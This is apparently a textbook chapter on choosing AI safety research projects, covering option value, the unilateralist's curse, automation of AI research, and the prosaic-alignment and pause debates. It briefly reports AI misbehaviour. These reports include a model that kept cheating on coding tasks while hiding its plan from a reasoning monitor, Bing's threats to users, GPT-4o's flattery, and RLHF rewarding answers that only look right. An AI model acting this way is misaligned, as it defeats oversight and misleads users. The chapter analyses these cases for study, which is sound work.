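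## Theory: reversible steps, waiting, and skills that keep options open

So far, the student's choice of project has been final. Real researchers can start on one topic, learn something and move to another, and some first projects make that easier than others. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It can favour a project whose own results look less valuable than another's.

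### Why an irreversible act has to earn more

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for wild land that somebody wants to develop. If people leave a valley alone this year, they can still build on it next year, but they can't turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. Suppose evidence about the worth of the wilderness will arrive in the meantime. Anyone who has already built can't use it, so the expected benefits of building now must exceed those of preservation by at least the value of keeping the choice open. The argument doesn't assume a dislike of risk, so it applies even to someone who cares only about average outcomes. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

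Economists call the extra amount *quasi-option value*. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, describes it as the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn. A student who will know no more in two years than today gains no quasi-option value by waiting.

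### What learning is worth to the student

Suppose the student starts on the audit, which has the highest expected choiceworthiness at 3.45. During the first year they may find out whether View 1 or View 2 is right about alignment research. Their moral credences stay where they were, at 0.65 for the catastrophe view and 0.35 for the present-harm view. The projects would then be worth the following:

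| Project | If alignment research lowers the risk | If it brings catastrophe sooner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Better training method | 6.85 | −7.45 |
| Audit of hiring software | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Test of carry-over to stronger models | 3.90 | 1.30 |

If the student learns that alignment research brings catastrophe sooner, they stay with the audit and gain nothing from the information. If they learn that it lowers the risk, they switch to the training method and gain 3.40 units. They give the second case a probability of 0.615, so finding out is worth 0.615 × 3.40, or 2.09 units.

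That assumes switching is free. A student who changes topic has to learn new methods, abandon half-finished work and perhaps find another supervisor, and records of scientists' careers show a measurable cost. If switching costs *s* in the same units, the value of learning is

0.615 × (3.4 − *s*)

It falls to 1.48 when *s* is 1 and to 0.25 when *s* is 3. It is zero when *s* is 3.4 or more, because the student would then stay with the audit whatever they learned.

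Real evidence is also inconclusive. If switching is free, a report that points the student to the right answer 80% of the time is worth 0.84 units instead of 2.09. A report that is right only two-thirds of the time is worth nothing. It should still change the student's beliefs, but never enough to make the training method the better choice. Before spending months on a question, it therefore helps to ask what answer would change the plan.

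Irreversibility matters most to a student who is already inclined towards the risky project. A more optimistic student might give a probability of 0.80 that alignment research lowers the risk. For this student the training method is worth 3.99 and the audit 3.45, so the student would choose the method if the choice were final. But nobody can withdraw a training method once companies have adopted it. If the student starts on the audit and switches only if the evidence supports it, the expected value is 0.80 × 6.85 + 0.20 × 3.45, or 6.17, compared with 3.99 for starting on the method.

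Waiting can also make the method less valuable, since another group may publish first or the method may arrive too late to use on the models where it was needed. In this case the student should still wait unless the delay would reduce the method's value by more than about 40%.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Some evidence about alignment research also arrives whatever a given researcher does. For example, a student who is busy with an audit can still watch how AI companies behave when a safety method improves. Other questions, such as whether alignment results carry over to stronger models, stay open until somebody does the research, so they won't be answered if every careful researcher waits.

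*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision, at least when the choice is all or nothing. "Keeping my options open" is therefore a weak reason for a choice unless the person can name what they expect to learn.

Inaction can also be irreversible. If someone waits for more evidence before controlling pollution, the ecosystem may collapse first. Both sides of the alignment dispute can use this argument. Supporters of View 1 can say the work should start now because a catastrophe that better alignment would have prevented is permanent, while supporters of View 2 can say it should wait because the early release of a dangerous system can't be undone. Option value can't settle which side is right, and a student who hears the argument from only one side should be suspicious.

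### Which research acts a person can take back

A research project consists of many acts, and most of the early ones are easy to undo.

| Act | What the researcher can still undo | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Everything but the hours | Knowledge in one person's head |
| Replicating a public result | Nearly everything | Perhaps a clearer recipe, if the researcher shares it |
| A private pilot | The decision to go further | What colleagues remember |
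| A preprint | Its errors, through a correction or withdrawal | The idea, and readers' copies |
| Released code or model weights | Future support and updates | Every downloaded copy, and whatever people build from it |
| A trained community | Recruitment and new grants | Skills, jobs and loyalties |

(*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and modify it.)

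The largest drop in reversibility comes between the pilot and the preprint, because once the preprint is public, the outcome depends on strangers and the research group can no longer reverse it by changing its mind.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat took an irreversible step by sharing an idea with colleagues. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which made a chain reaction and an enormous explosion possible. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project, according to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, but he could not take back what he had told people.

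Before deciding, the student could spend a few weeks comparing release dates with safety improvements, or talking to people who have taken part in release decisions. Either would provide direct evidence about what companies do with training methods that work, which is where Views 1 and 2 disagree. A private pilot of the student's method would take little effort and be just as easy to abandon, but it would only show whether the method works.

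Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't find the mistakes in an unpublished result or put it to good use. The table is a guide to ordering the steps so that the student does the checks that could change their mind before taking the step they can't reverse.

### Is a research programme easier to stop than to start?

Some supporters of AI safety research argue that doubt is a reason to continue. A programme takes years to build up its supervisors, software and shared knowledge, but a funder can end it with one decision. They reason that people can stop the work if it turns out to be harmful, but may be too late to start it if it turns out to be vital.

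Critics reply that people who earn a living from a field rarely conclude that it should close. They have salaries, students and a professional identity to protect, and outsiders with nothing at stake often can't judge the work. The critics have the better argument about whole fields. Ending a programme also doesn't withdraw the papers and code it has already released.

A single student can stop fairly easily in the first year, but stopping gets harder just as it becomes more valuable. Suppose the student had started on the training method and then learned that alignment research brings catastrophe sooner. Moving to the audit would gain 10.90 units, more than three times the gain from switching in the other direction. By the third year, however, the student has a visa, a supervisor and a reputation tied to the method. The table leaves out what the student would lose by switching because it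 counts only effects on the world. A partial remedy is to write down at the start, perhaps with a friend outside the laboratory, what evidence would be enough to stop.

### Why one optimist is enough

The unilateralist's curse makes publication even riskier, because several groups could often release the same result, and only one of them has to overestimate the benefits for it to come out. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a similar problem with auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

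Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the curse, model it with some simple statistics. Suppose a result has a true value of −1, so that publishing it does harm. Each group estimates the value with a random error whose average is zero and whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single group makes that mistake with probability 16%. If *N* groups make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

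1 − 0.84ᴺ

The chance is about even with four groups and 58% with five. It rises because each added group is another chance for somebody to be wrong in the same direction, even though no group has become more careless.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The most obvious is for the groups to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This often fails because people can discuss a question at length and still disagree, as the forecasters who debated AI risk did. Sharing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent if the information itself is dangerous to disclose.

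A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what the result is probably worth given that every other group has looked at it and held back. A sensible bidder at an auction does the same and offers less than the item seems to be worth. If the true values of such results are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy is to publish only when the estimate exceeds 0.54 with two groups, or 1 with four.

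The remaining remedy restricts what groups do without requiring them to change their beliefs, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Groups might follow an existing rule, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result. Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the tallest person decide, because extra groups then no longer add chances of a mistake.

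The same model shows how the rules compare for five groups. Each figure is the chance that the result comes out.

| Rule | Harmful result (−1) | Helpful result (+1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each group follows its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| One fixed group decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each group publishes only above an estimate of 1 | 11% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

A vote does best, and the higher bar does nearly as well without any communication. Neither loses much when the result is good. These figures hold only if the groups make independent errors. If all five groups rely on the same few papers and make the same mistake, a vote is no better than one group's opinion, and the harmful result gets out 16% of the time under every rule that uses a bar of zero.

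Groups can also hold back by consensus. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines. Some scientific journals later agreed to screen papers that might help someone make a biological weapon.

When groups vote, it is hard to decide who should take part. Some people can't carry out a project because they decided years ago that it was a bad idea and never built the equipment. If only groups able to carry out the project vote, those doubters have no say. In AI, those able to run a large alignment experiment are mostly people who believed in such experiments enough to learn how.

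The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of five reviewers can block a project whose true value is +1, the chance that at least one of them does is again 58%. The sign screen, which drops a project if it is negative on any worldview, has the same weakness when the student lets every critic add a worldview, because fewer good projects survive as the student consults more people.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history seems to favour people who acted alone, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle doesn't obviously pass a historical test. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Thomas Austin is a counterexample. He brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859, which led to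 the ruin of large areas of farmland. People may also remember the successes better than the failures.

Bostrom and colleagues' more convincing reply is that scholars used to defer far too much to authority, so a push towards acting alone did them good. Modern science rewards whoever publishes first, which makes the curse worse. This is surely true of AI research. Still, the curse applies to acts that one group can impose on everyone, such as releasing model weights. A student who audits hiring software against the prevailing opinion of their department puts few other people at risk.

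### Skills that serve more than one worldview

The value of an option depends on being able to use it. A student who learns that alignment research helps but doesn't know how to train a model faces a high *s*. If the first project teaches skills that lower *s* from 3 to 1, the value of the same evidence rises about sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.48.

All three projects need someone who can design a valid test. An auditor has to show that software rejects people because of their race or sex rather than something correlated with it. A researcher on the carry-over test has to show that a stronger model really behaves better and hasn't merely recognised the test. Statistics, careful measurement and clear writing about uncertain results are useful for both projects. Training and modifying models is essential for the method, useful for the carry-over test and less useful for the audit. Knowledge of employment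 law hardly helps outside the audit. A very narrow specialism is a similar investment to a fishing fleet, which the OECD gives as an example of equipment that can't easily be converted to another use.

People can easily overestimate how widely a skill applies. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* appears beside a list of AI careers that includes technical safety research, security, governance, hardware and grantmaking. Someone with sound technical training could move between several of these. But the core problems and emerging priorities that the charity lists, from loss of control to the moral status of digital minds, don't include discrimination. A skill might therefore suit every career on the list and still be of little use to someone who comes to hold View 3.

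General skills also qualify people for harmful work. A student who becomes excellent at training models can join an alignment team or, for three times the salary, a capabilities team. On View 2, the option to join the capabilities team has negative value if the student might take it. Option value calculations assume that the person who chooses later will choose well, but years in a well-paid job can change what somebody thinks is good.

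### How fast skills lose their value

The usual advice to beginners is to learn skills that will last. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which makes it much harder to know which skills those will be.

*When AI builds itself* describes a typical career at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified. With experience, they are given a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. AI has therefore taken over most of the work that beginners used to learn from.

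AI is also taking on more senior work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Even if the true share were half as large, the increase would be remarkable for a six-month period.

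An outside assessment supports the general picture, though the size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

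The evidence closest to the student's choice comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five AI agents the job of reducing ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattering users and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers used a separate benchmark that the agents never saw to check whether the improvement was real.

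For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

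The contest was uneven because the humans submitted an idea once and never saw a score, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates its result. Researchers at leading companies might also have produced stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people decide what to measure and build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also limit the claim to faults that a benchmark can measure.

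Even with those limits, the study matters a great deal for the student, because the better training method is the kind of project the agents did well. The values in the example subtract what would have happened without the student, which now includes work by AI agents. If agents would have achieved 70% of the method's effect without the student, all the method's values shrink to 30% of their former size, and the method is worth only 2.06 even if it is certain that alignment research lowers the risk. The student would then no longer switch from the audit to the method. The evidence that was worth 2.09 units is now worth 0.28, and only because it might lead the student to the carry-over test. The method's possible harm shrinks by the same proportion, so anyone who holds View 2 has less reason to worry about it.

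Deciding what to measure looks safer from automation than inventing training methods, though perhaps not for long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Advice to move from execution to judgement may be right for students now, but it depends on judgement remaining useful for longer than execution did.

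Knowledge of a subject outside computing may stay useful longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Experts succeeded only modestly more often than people with intermediate knowledge. For the audit, this suggests that a few months spent learning how employers hire would help a lot, and that another three years would add much less.

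The total value of a skill depends heavily on how fast that value declines. Suppose a skill adds one unit of value in its first year of use. It adds 10 units in total if it loses a tenth of its remaining value each year, but only 2 if it loses half. A skill that takes two years to learn could be well worth learning at the slower rate and a poor choice at the faster one, and nobody has measured which rate applies to AI research.

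### Learning first or acting now

One reason to build skills first is that careers are long. Someone aged 25 may work for another 40 years, and early projects usually achieve little compared with later ones. There will also be more evidence about alignment research by the time those later projects begin. Experience also reduces the random errors in a researcher's judgement, which cause all the harm in the model of the unilateralist's curse.

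The case against waiting is that the 40 years may not be worth much if AI systems soon do most research, or if people make the important decisions about AI before the student is ready. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Waiting also does nothing about harm that is already happening. If a company's software is rejecting qualified applicants now, an audit in 2029 won't help the people it turns away before then.

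If two years of training would double the effect of a student's project, training first is better if the project has more than a 50% chance of still mattering afterwards. If automation makes half of that training useless, the training raises the effect by only 50%, and the chance has to be above 67%. Someone who expects AI to change society gradually would easily put the chance above both thresholds, while someone who expects AI to take over most AI research within three years might put it below both.

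The choice between starting a project and building skills first is usually less stark than it sounds, because people learn research mainly by doing it. A student who spends eight months auditing one company's hiring software learns measurement skills, produces something useful and gets an early chance to switch. The same student could spend two years on courses and preparation and end up with nothing useful if the field changed in that time. Long preparation makes sense for work in which beginners could do real damage, such as research on dangerous biological capabilities. It also makes sense for skills that take years to learn and that AI systems are still bad at, though there are probably fewer of these each year.

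## A disputed case: research on aligning current AI models

The better training method in the three-project example is worth 10 on View 1 and −12 on View 2. Real researchers disagree in much the same way about *prosaic alignment*, which means aligning AI systems built with known methods, such as today's language models. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at the 2016 blog post in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the case for this work. Christiano argued that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Nobody would know how to align such a system, so he thought researchers should start working on that case straight away.

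Most alignment researchers now work this way. Some people are as afraid of an AI catastrophe as Christiano was, but think the work makes one more likely.

### How the work could do harm

Alignment research can help fund faster AI development. A model that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is easier to sell, and the revenue pays for chips and staff for the next model. This can happen even if the researchers never work on capabilities.

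The research can also remove a company's reason to delay releasing a model. Once a researcher fixes the fault that caused the delay, the company can release the model, even if it has other dangers that nobody has checked for.

Critics also worry that alignment work hides warning signs. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, reports their fear that it reduces the chance of a "warning shot", an accident that frightens people into pausing AI research. This argument treats preventing an accident as a harm, so it needs good evidence that the accident would have led to a pause. A simpler version of the worry is that training can hide a fault without removing it. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

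In 2021, someone asked Christiano to imagine that, a century later, his research had clearly turned out badly for the world, and to explain what had happened. He thought the most plausible story was that he had crowded out people who would have done more or better work. He then listed persuading others of something false, making irresponsible projects look respectable, making people worry less about alignment, and, last, bringing dangerous AI sooner. He was judging his own career, before ChatGPT existed, but his list is a useful reminder that research could do harm in ways other than speeding up AI.

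### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

In November 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai generalised the argument about release. The news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment had made Dai uneasy. Dai divides safety problems into *legible* ones, which company leaders and governments can recognise and understand, and *illegible* ones, which are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a model with an unsolved problem they can see, but may well release one with a problem they don't know about.

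If this is right, solving a visible problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the hidden ones. Dai concludes that, for preventing extinction, work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because it gives leaders a reason to wait. The carry-over test can therefore be worth 2 on View 2, because it might show that a seemingly finished method fails on stronger models.

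On Dai's argument, a project can also change from helpful to harmful partway through. Getting company leaders to take a hidden problem seriously is useful, but then solving it while other problems remain hidden may do harm. Dai advises people to change direction at that point instead of continuing out of institutional and career momentum.

The argument can be written as a condition. The work is harmful if

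*q* × *u* > *r*

where *q* is the chance that it brings release forward, *u* is the added risk from hidden problems if it does, and *r* is the risk that it removes.

In the earlier invented case, a method cuts a model's chance of causing a serious accident from 3% to 0.8%. Suppose that hidden problems add 5 percentage points of risk if the company releases the model today, and that other people's research lowers this by half a point each month. Without the method, a cautious company waits six months for an equally good fix from someone else, and by then the hidden risk is down to 2 points. With the method, it releases the model today, so the method adds 3 points of risk. If the company would have released the model today anyway, the method lowers the risk by 2.2 points.

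Here *u* is 3, and *r* is 2.2 × (1 − *q*), because the method removes the visible risk only if the company wouldn't have waited. The method does harm on average if *q* is above about 42%.

That threshold depends heavily on how well people use the extra time. If research lowers the hidden risk by only 0.1 points each month, waiting six months lowers it by 0.6 points, and *q* has to be above 79%. Some of Dai's critics expect little from the extra time. They point out that many hidden problems are philosophical puzzles that matter only for enormously capable AI, and they would leave those to later, aligned AI systems.

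### Whether companies would release anyway

The most important reply to Dai is that companies don't wait. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) calls it naive to think that they will slow down because they can't align their models. Halberstadt argues that with so much money at stake, companies without good methods will use tricks that appear to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. If so, *q* is close to zero, and good alignment research replaces bad fixes instead of ending a delay.

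Past releases partly support this reply. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. But Microsoft had already put a version of the same model into its Bing search engine in February, where its replies included threats to some users and a declaration of love to a journalist. Microsoft kept the service running and limited the length of conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o's replies excessively flattering, although some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. These well-known cases show that companies sometimes wait and sometimes don't, but they are too few to give a value for *q*.

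Even if companies never wait to release their models, that only addresses the fear that alignment research leads to earlier releases. Companies still earn more from well-behaved models, and the public still sees fewer accidents.

According to Dai's summary, Christiano defends this research by arguing that researchers often have to solve visible problems before hidden ones. For example, nobody knows how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, and people who have never aligned a current model may lack the knowledge to try. Dai would ask whether some even less visible problems are safer and more valuable to work on.

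Other critics distrust any argument that people shouldn't improve something because others will respond badly. This instinct is reasonable, but it would also excuse capabilities research, because a more capable model does no harm until somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it.

Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and spending on safety is a tiny fraction of that. It is therefore much easier for alignment researchers to noticeably expand their own field than to accidentally change the overall pace of AI.

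A simple calculation compares the research a project adds with the research lost if the project makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose an average researcher does *x* units of alignment work a month and has *n* months left before dangerous AI arrives. They contribute *x* × *n* units in that time. If their project brings the date forward by *m* months and *p* people work on alignment, the field loses *x* × *m* × *p* units. With 36 months left and 1,000 researchers, the field loses more than the researcher contributes if *m* is above 0.036 months, about 26 hours.

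Twenty-six hours is a lot for one project. If 1,000 projects brought the date forward by six months, each would account for a little over four hours. On these numbers, the average project easily adds more hours than it takes away. But the calculation assumes that all alignment work is equally useful. Dai would object that the added hours may not include work on hidden problems, as the lost hours do.

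### The earlier dispute over human feedback

Alignment researchers had a similar argument about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of outputs from a model, and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then rewards the first model for outputs the second scores highly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise but can't easily specify in code. They hoped the method would be a step towards aligning more capable systems.

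RLHF also made language models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which was trained in the same way, came out that November and set off a commercial race.

Critics said alignment researchers had developed the technique that made chatbots sell. Some added that RLHF made the hidden problems worse. It rewards a model for answers people approve of, so the model may learn to give answers that look right when people can't tell whether they are.

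Christiano defended the work in early 2023, arguing that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that as the method became more valuable, somebody else became more certain to develop it. And he thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice.

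The essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* defends this research more generally, arguing that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. According to the essay, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so they mostly did theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. If this is right, anyone who wants alignment research to flourish has to accept some progress in capabilities.

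The comparison with GPT-3 is strong evidence that RLHF made models more useful, since people preferred the outputs of an RLHF-trained model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. But it doesn't show how much sooner ChatGPT arrived, because that depends on what other developers would have done without RLHF. Christiano's defence is plausible here, but it also weakens the case for the work, because if somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, the original researchers can claim only a small part of its safety benefit too.

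### "Stop unilaterally, raise awareness"

In autumn 2026, people who fear an AI catastrophe argued about whether anyone should work at the leading AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander started the debate. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says the best outcome would be a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. In Plan C, his fallback if the race continues, the companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they can and then agree to stop just short of superintelligence. They would use their lead to do alignment research with the help of very advanced AI, and release a system they hope is aligned just before less careful rivals catch up.

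Alexander argues against the view that the only ethical course is to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. As he describes it, this view requires careful companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees to resign even from alignment jobs, and countries to restrict AI even if other countries don't. He thinks this sacrifices Plan C for a tiny improvement, if any, in the chance of Plan A.

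Plan C makes research on current models very valuable, since a careful company needs a good alignment team when it stops to work on alignment. The plan assumes that careful companies will have a lead and will be willing to use it for this work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month to use. If so, even a good team would barely have time to start.

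Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that companies reduce risk through costly measures, such as monitoring models more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous, which they can take only if they are ahead. If the leaders paused, he argues, their rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.

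The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied two days after Alexander's post in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that stopping does much damage to Plan C. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could damage it and reasonable forms would probably help it, though he admits it is unclear whether the effect would be good or bad. His case depends on whether people who resign and raise the alarm make a pause more likely, and he thinks they obviously do.

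The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research on its own terms and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would start training again if nobody else paused.

Irving argues that it would be no easier to get a company to promise to pause if its rivals do, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about those rivals, which companies rarely do. His plan assumes instead that a company can pause for a while without losing much and that some rivals might follow.

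A made-up example shows how much a restart matters. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% with a global pause and 30% in a race that includes the careful company. If the chance of a global pause is 10%, the overall chance of a good outcome is 35%. Suppose also that the chance of a good outcome in the race falls from 30% to 20% if the careful company stops for good. Stopping is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a global pause by more than 15 percentage points. If the company restarts after a few months and the chance of a good outcome in the race falls only to 28%, an increase of about 3.5 points is enough. Someone who thinks one company's pause would raise the chance of a global pause by 5 points would therefore have reason to reject a permanent stop but support Irving's temporary one.

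In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. He says the plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalist one, because in both the people in front believe they are the good side and therefore speed up. He quotes Alexander's earlier praise for methods of winning, such as logical debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas racing works equally well for both.

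Buterin's objection is partly moral, but it also relies on a factual claim that many companies and countries will reason this way about themselves. If they do, Plan C helps create the race it is meant to survive. If less careful companies would race just as hard whatever the careful ones did, this part of the objection is no longer persuasive. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in any of this.

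Alexander answered that he would like every country to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally or good people to desert its army. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers other analogies, including a company that works on AI safety and then starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. Ukraine's army wouldn't destroy Ukraine by winning, but a doomsday device is deadly whoever builds it. Choosing between the analogies depends on how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be than a careless company's, and neither analogy provides evidence about that.

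People who know current models well are uncertain too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's systems nearly always strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend. If they do, he is about 80% confident that early superintelligent systems will too. He still puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%, because such systems go wrong in rare cases. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt instead thinks most of the risk comes from systems whose goals are consistently bad. If RohanS is right, a method that improves a model's typical behaviour may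 remove very little of the risk, so *r* could be small even if the method works.

For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) privately exchanged statements and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to publish. They convinced each other on many points, and their positions moved much closer together. By contrast, concerned experts and sceptics barely changed their views in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate.

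The difference may be partly because the two groups were discussing different questions. Concerned experts and sceptics were arguing about whether AI is dangerous at all, while Herd and cousin_it both wanted to reduce the danger and were discussing how to divide effort. They were also only two people, and both had volunteered to revise their views in response to the other's.

In a comment on Halberstadt's essay, Seth Herd concludes that people should work on both alignment and slowing AI down, because each helps in different possible futures. He knows of nobody who has weighed the benefits and harms at length and concluded that independent alignment research should stop. His conclusion assumes that alignment research interferes only slightly with efforts to slow AI down (in the terms used above, that *q* is small).

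### If somebody else would take the job

Halberstadt thinks the dispute about prosaic alignment is a poor reason to refuse a job at an AI company. Many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a company that loses one applicant will hire another, equally able, who doesn't care about extinction. That person will fix whatever the company needs fixed before its next release. Someone who does care could look for methods that might work on much stronger systems, and would have more influence inside the company than outside it.

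This is the replaceability argument, and its familiar weakness is that the same reasoning seems to justify taking a job in capabilities research. Halberstadt admits this in a footnote. He gives no clear-cut answer, but he says that capabilities research at the leading companies is obviously bad, while prosaic alignment is borderline.

The commenter RationalElf drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if someone equally good would take the job, a person who worries about extinction can leave it to them and do work that only a worried person would do. But RationalElf doesn't believe such replacements are available, because alignment posts at the top companies sometimes stay empty or go to clearly weaker candidates. Halberstadt replied that his advice is for people who would otherwise not work on AI safety. He gave himself as an example, since his alternative is an ordinary software job.

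Both can be right. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a worried applicant would do work worth 10 in an alignment job and the replacement would do work worth 7. Taking the job adds 3, which is better than an ordinary software job that adds 0 but worse than a job at an independent evaluator that adds 5. On View 2, the work might be worth −12 whoever does it. Taking the job would then make no difference to the outcome, but doing the work would still be objectionable on many moral views.

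Halberstadt's argument depends on a supply of equally good applicants, so it applies less to a student with an unusual project. He also accepts that whether prosaic alignment helps or harms overall matters a great deal to an independent researcher choosing a direction.

### What benchmark scores can show

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much apparent progress in AI safety is really general progress in capability, a question closer to a student's choice of topic. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then reduced these to one capability score per model with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety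 benchmark.

On tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, the rankings had a correlation of roughly 0.8 with capability, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Tests of social bias and of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, were much less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, the more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they recommend benchmarks on which scores don't rise automatically with general progress.

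A student can judge how replaceable a project is by checking whether the scores it aims to improve already rise as models get larger. If every larger model scores higher on a truthfulness test, for example, companies will probably improve those scores without the student's help.

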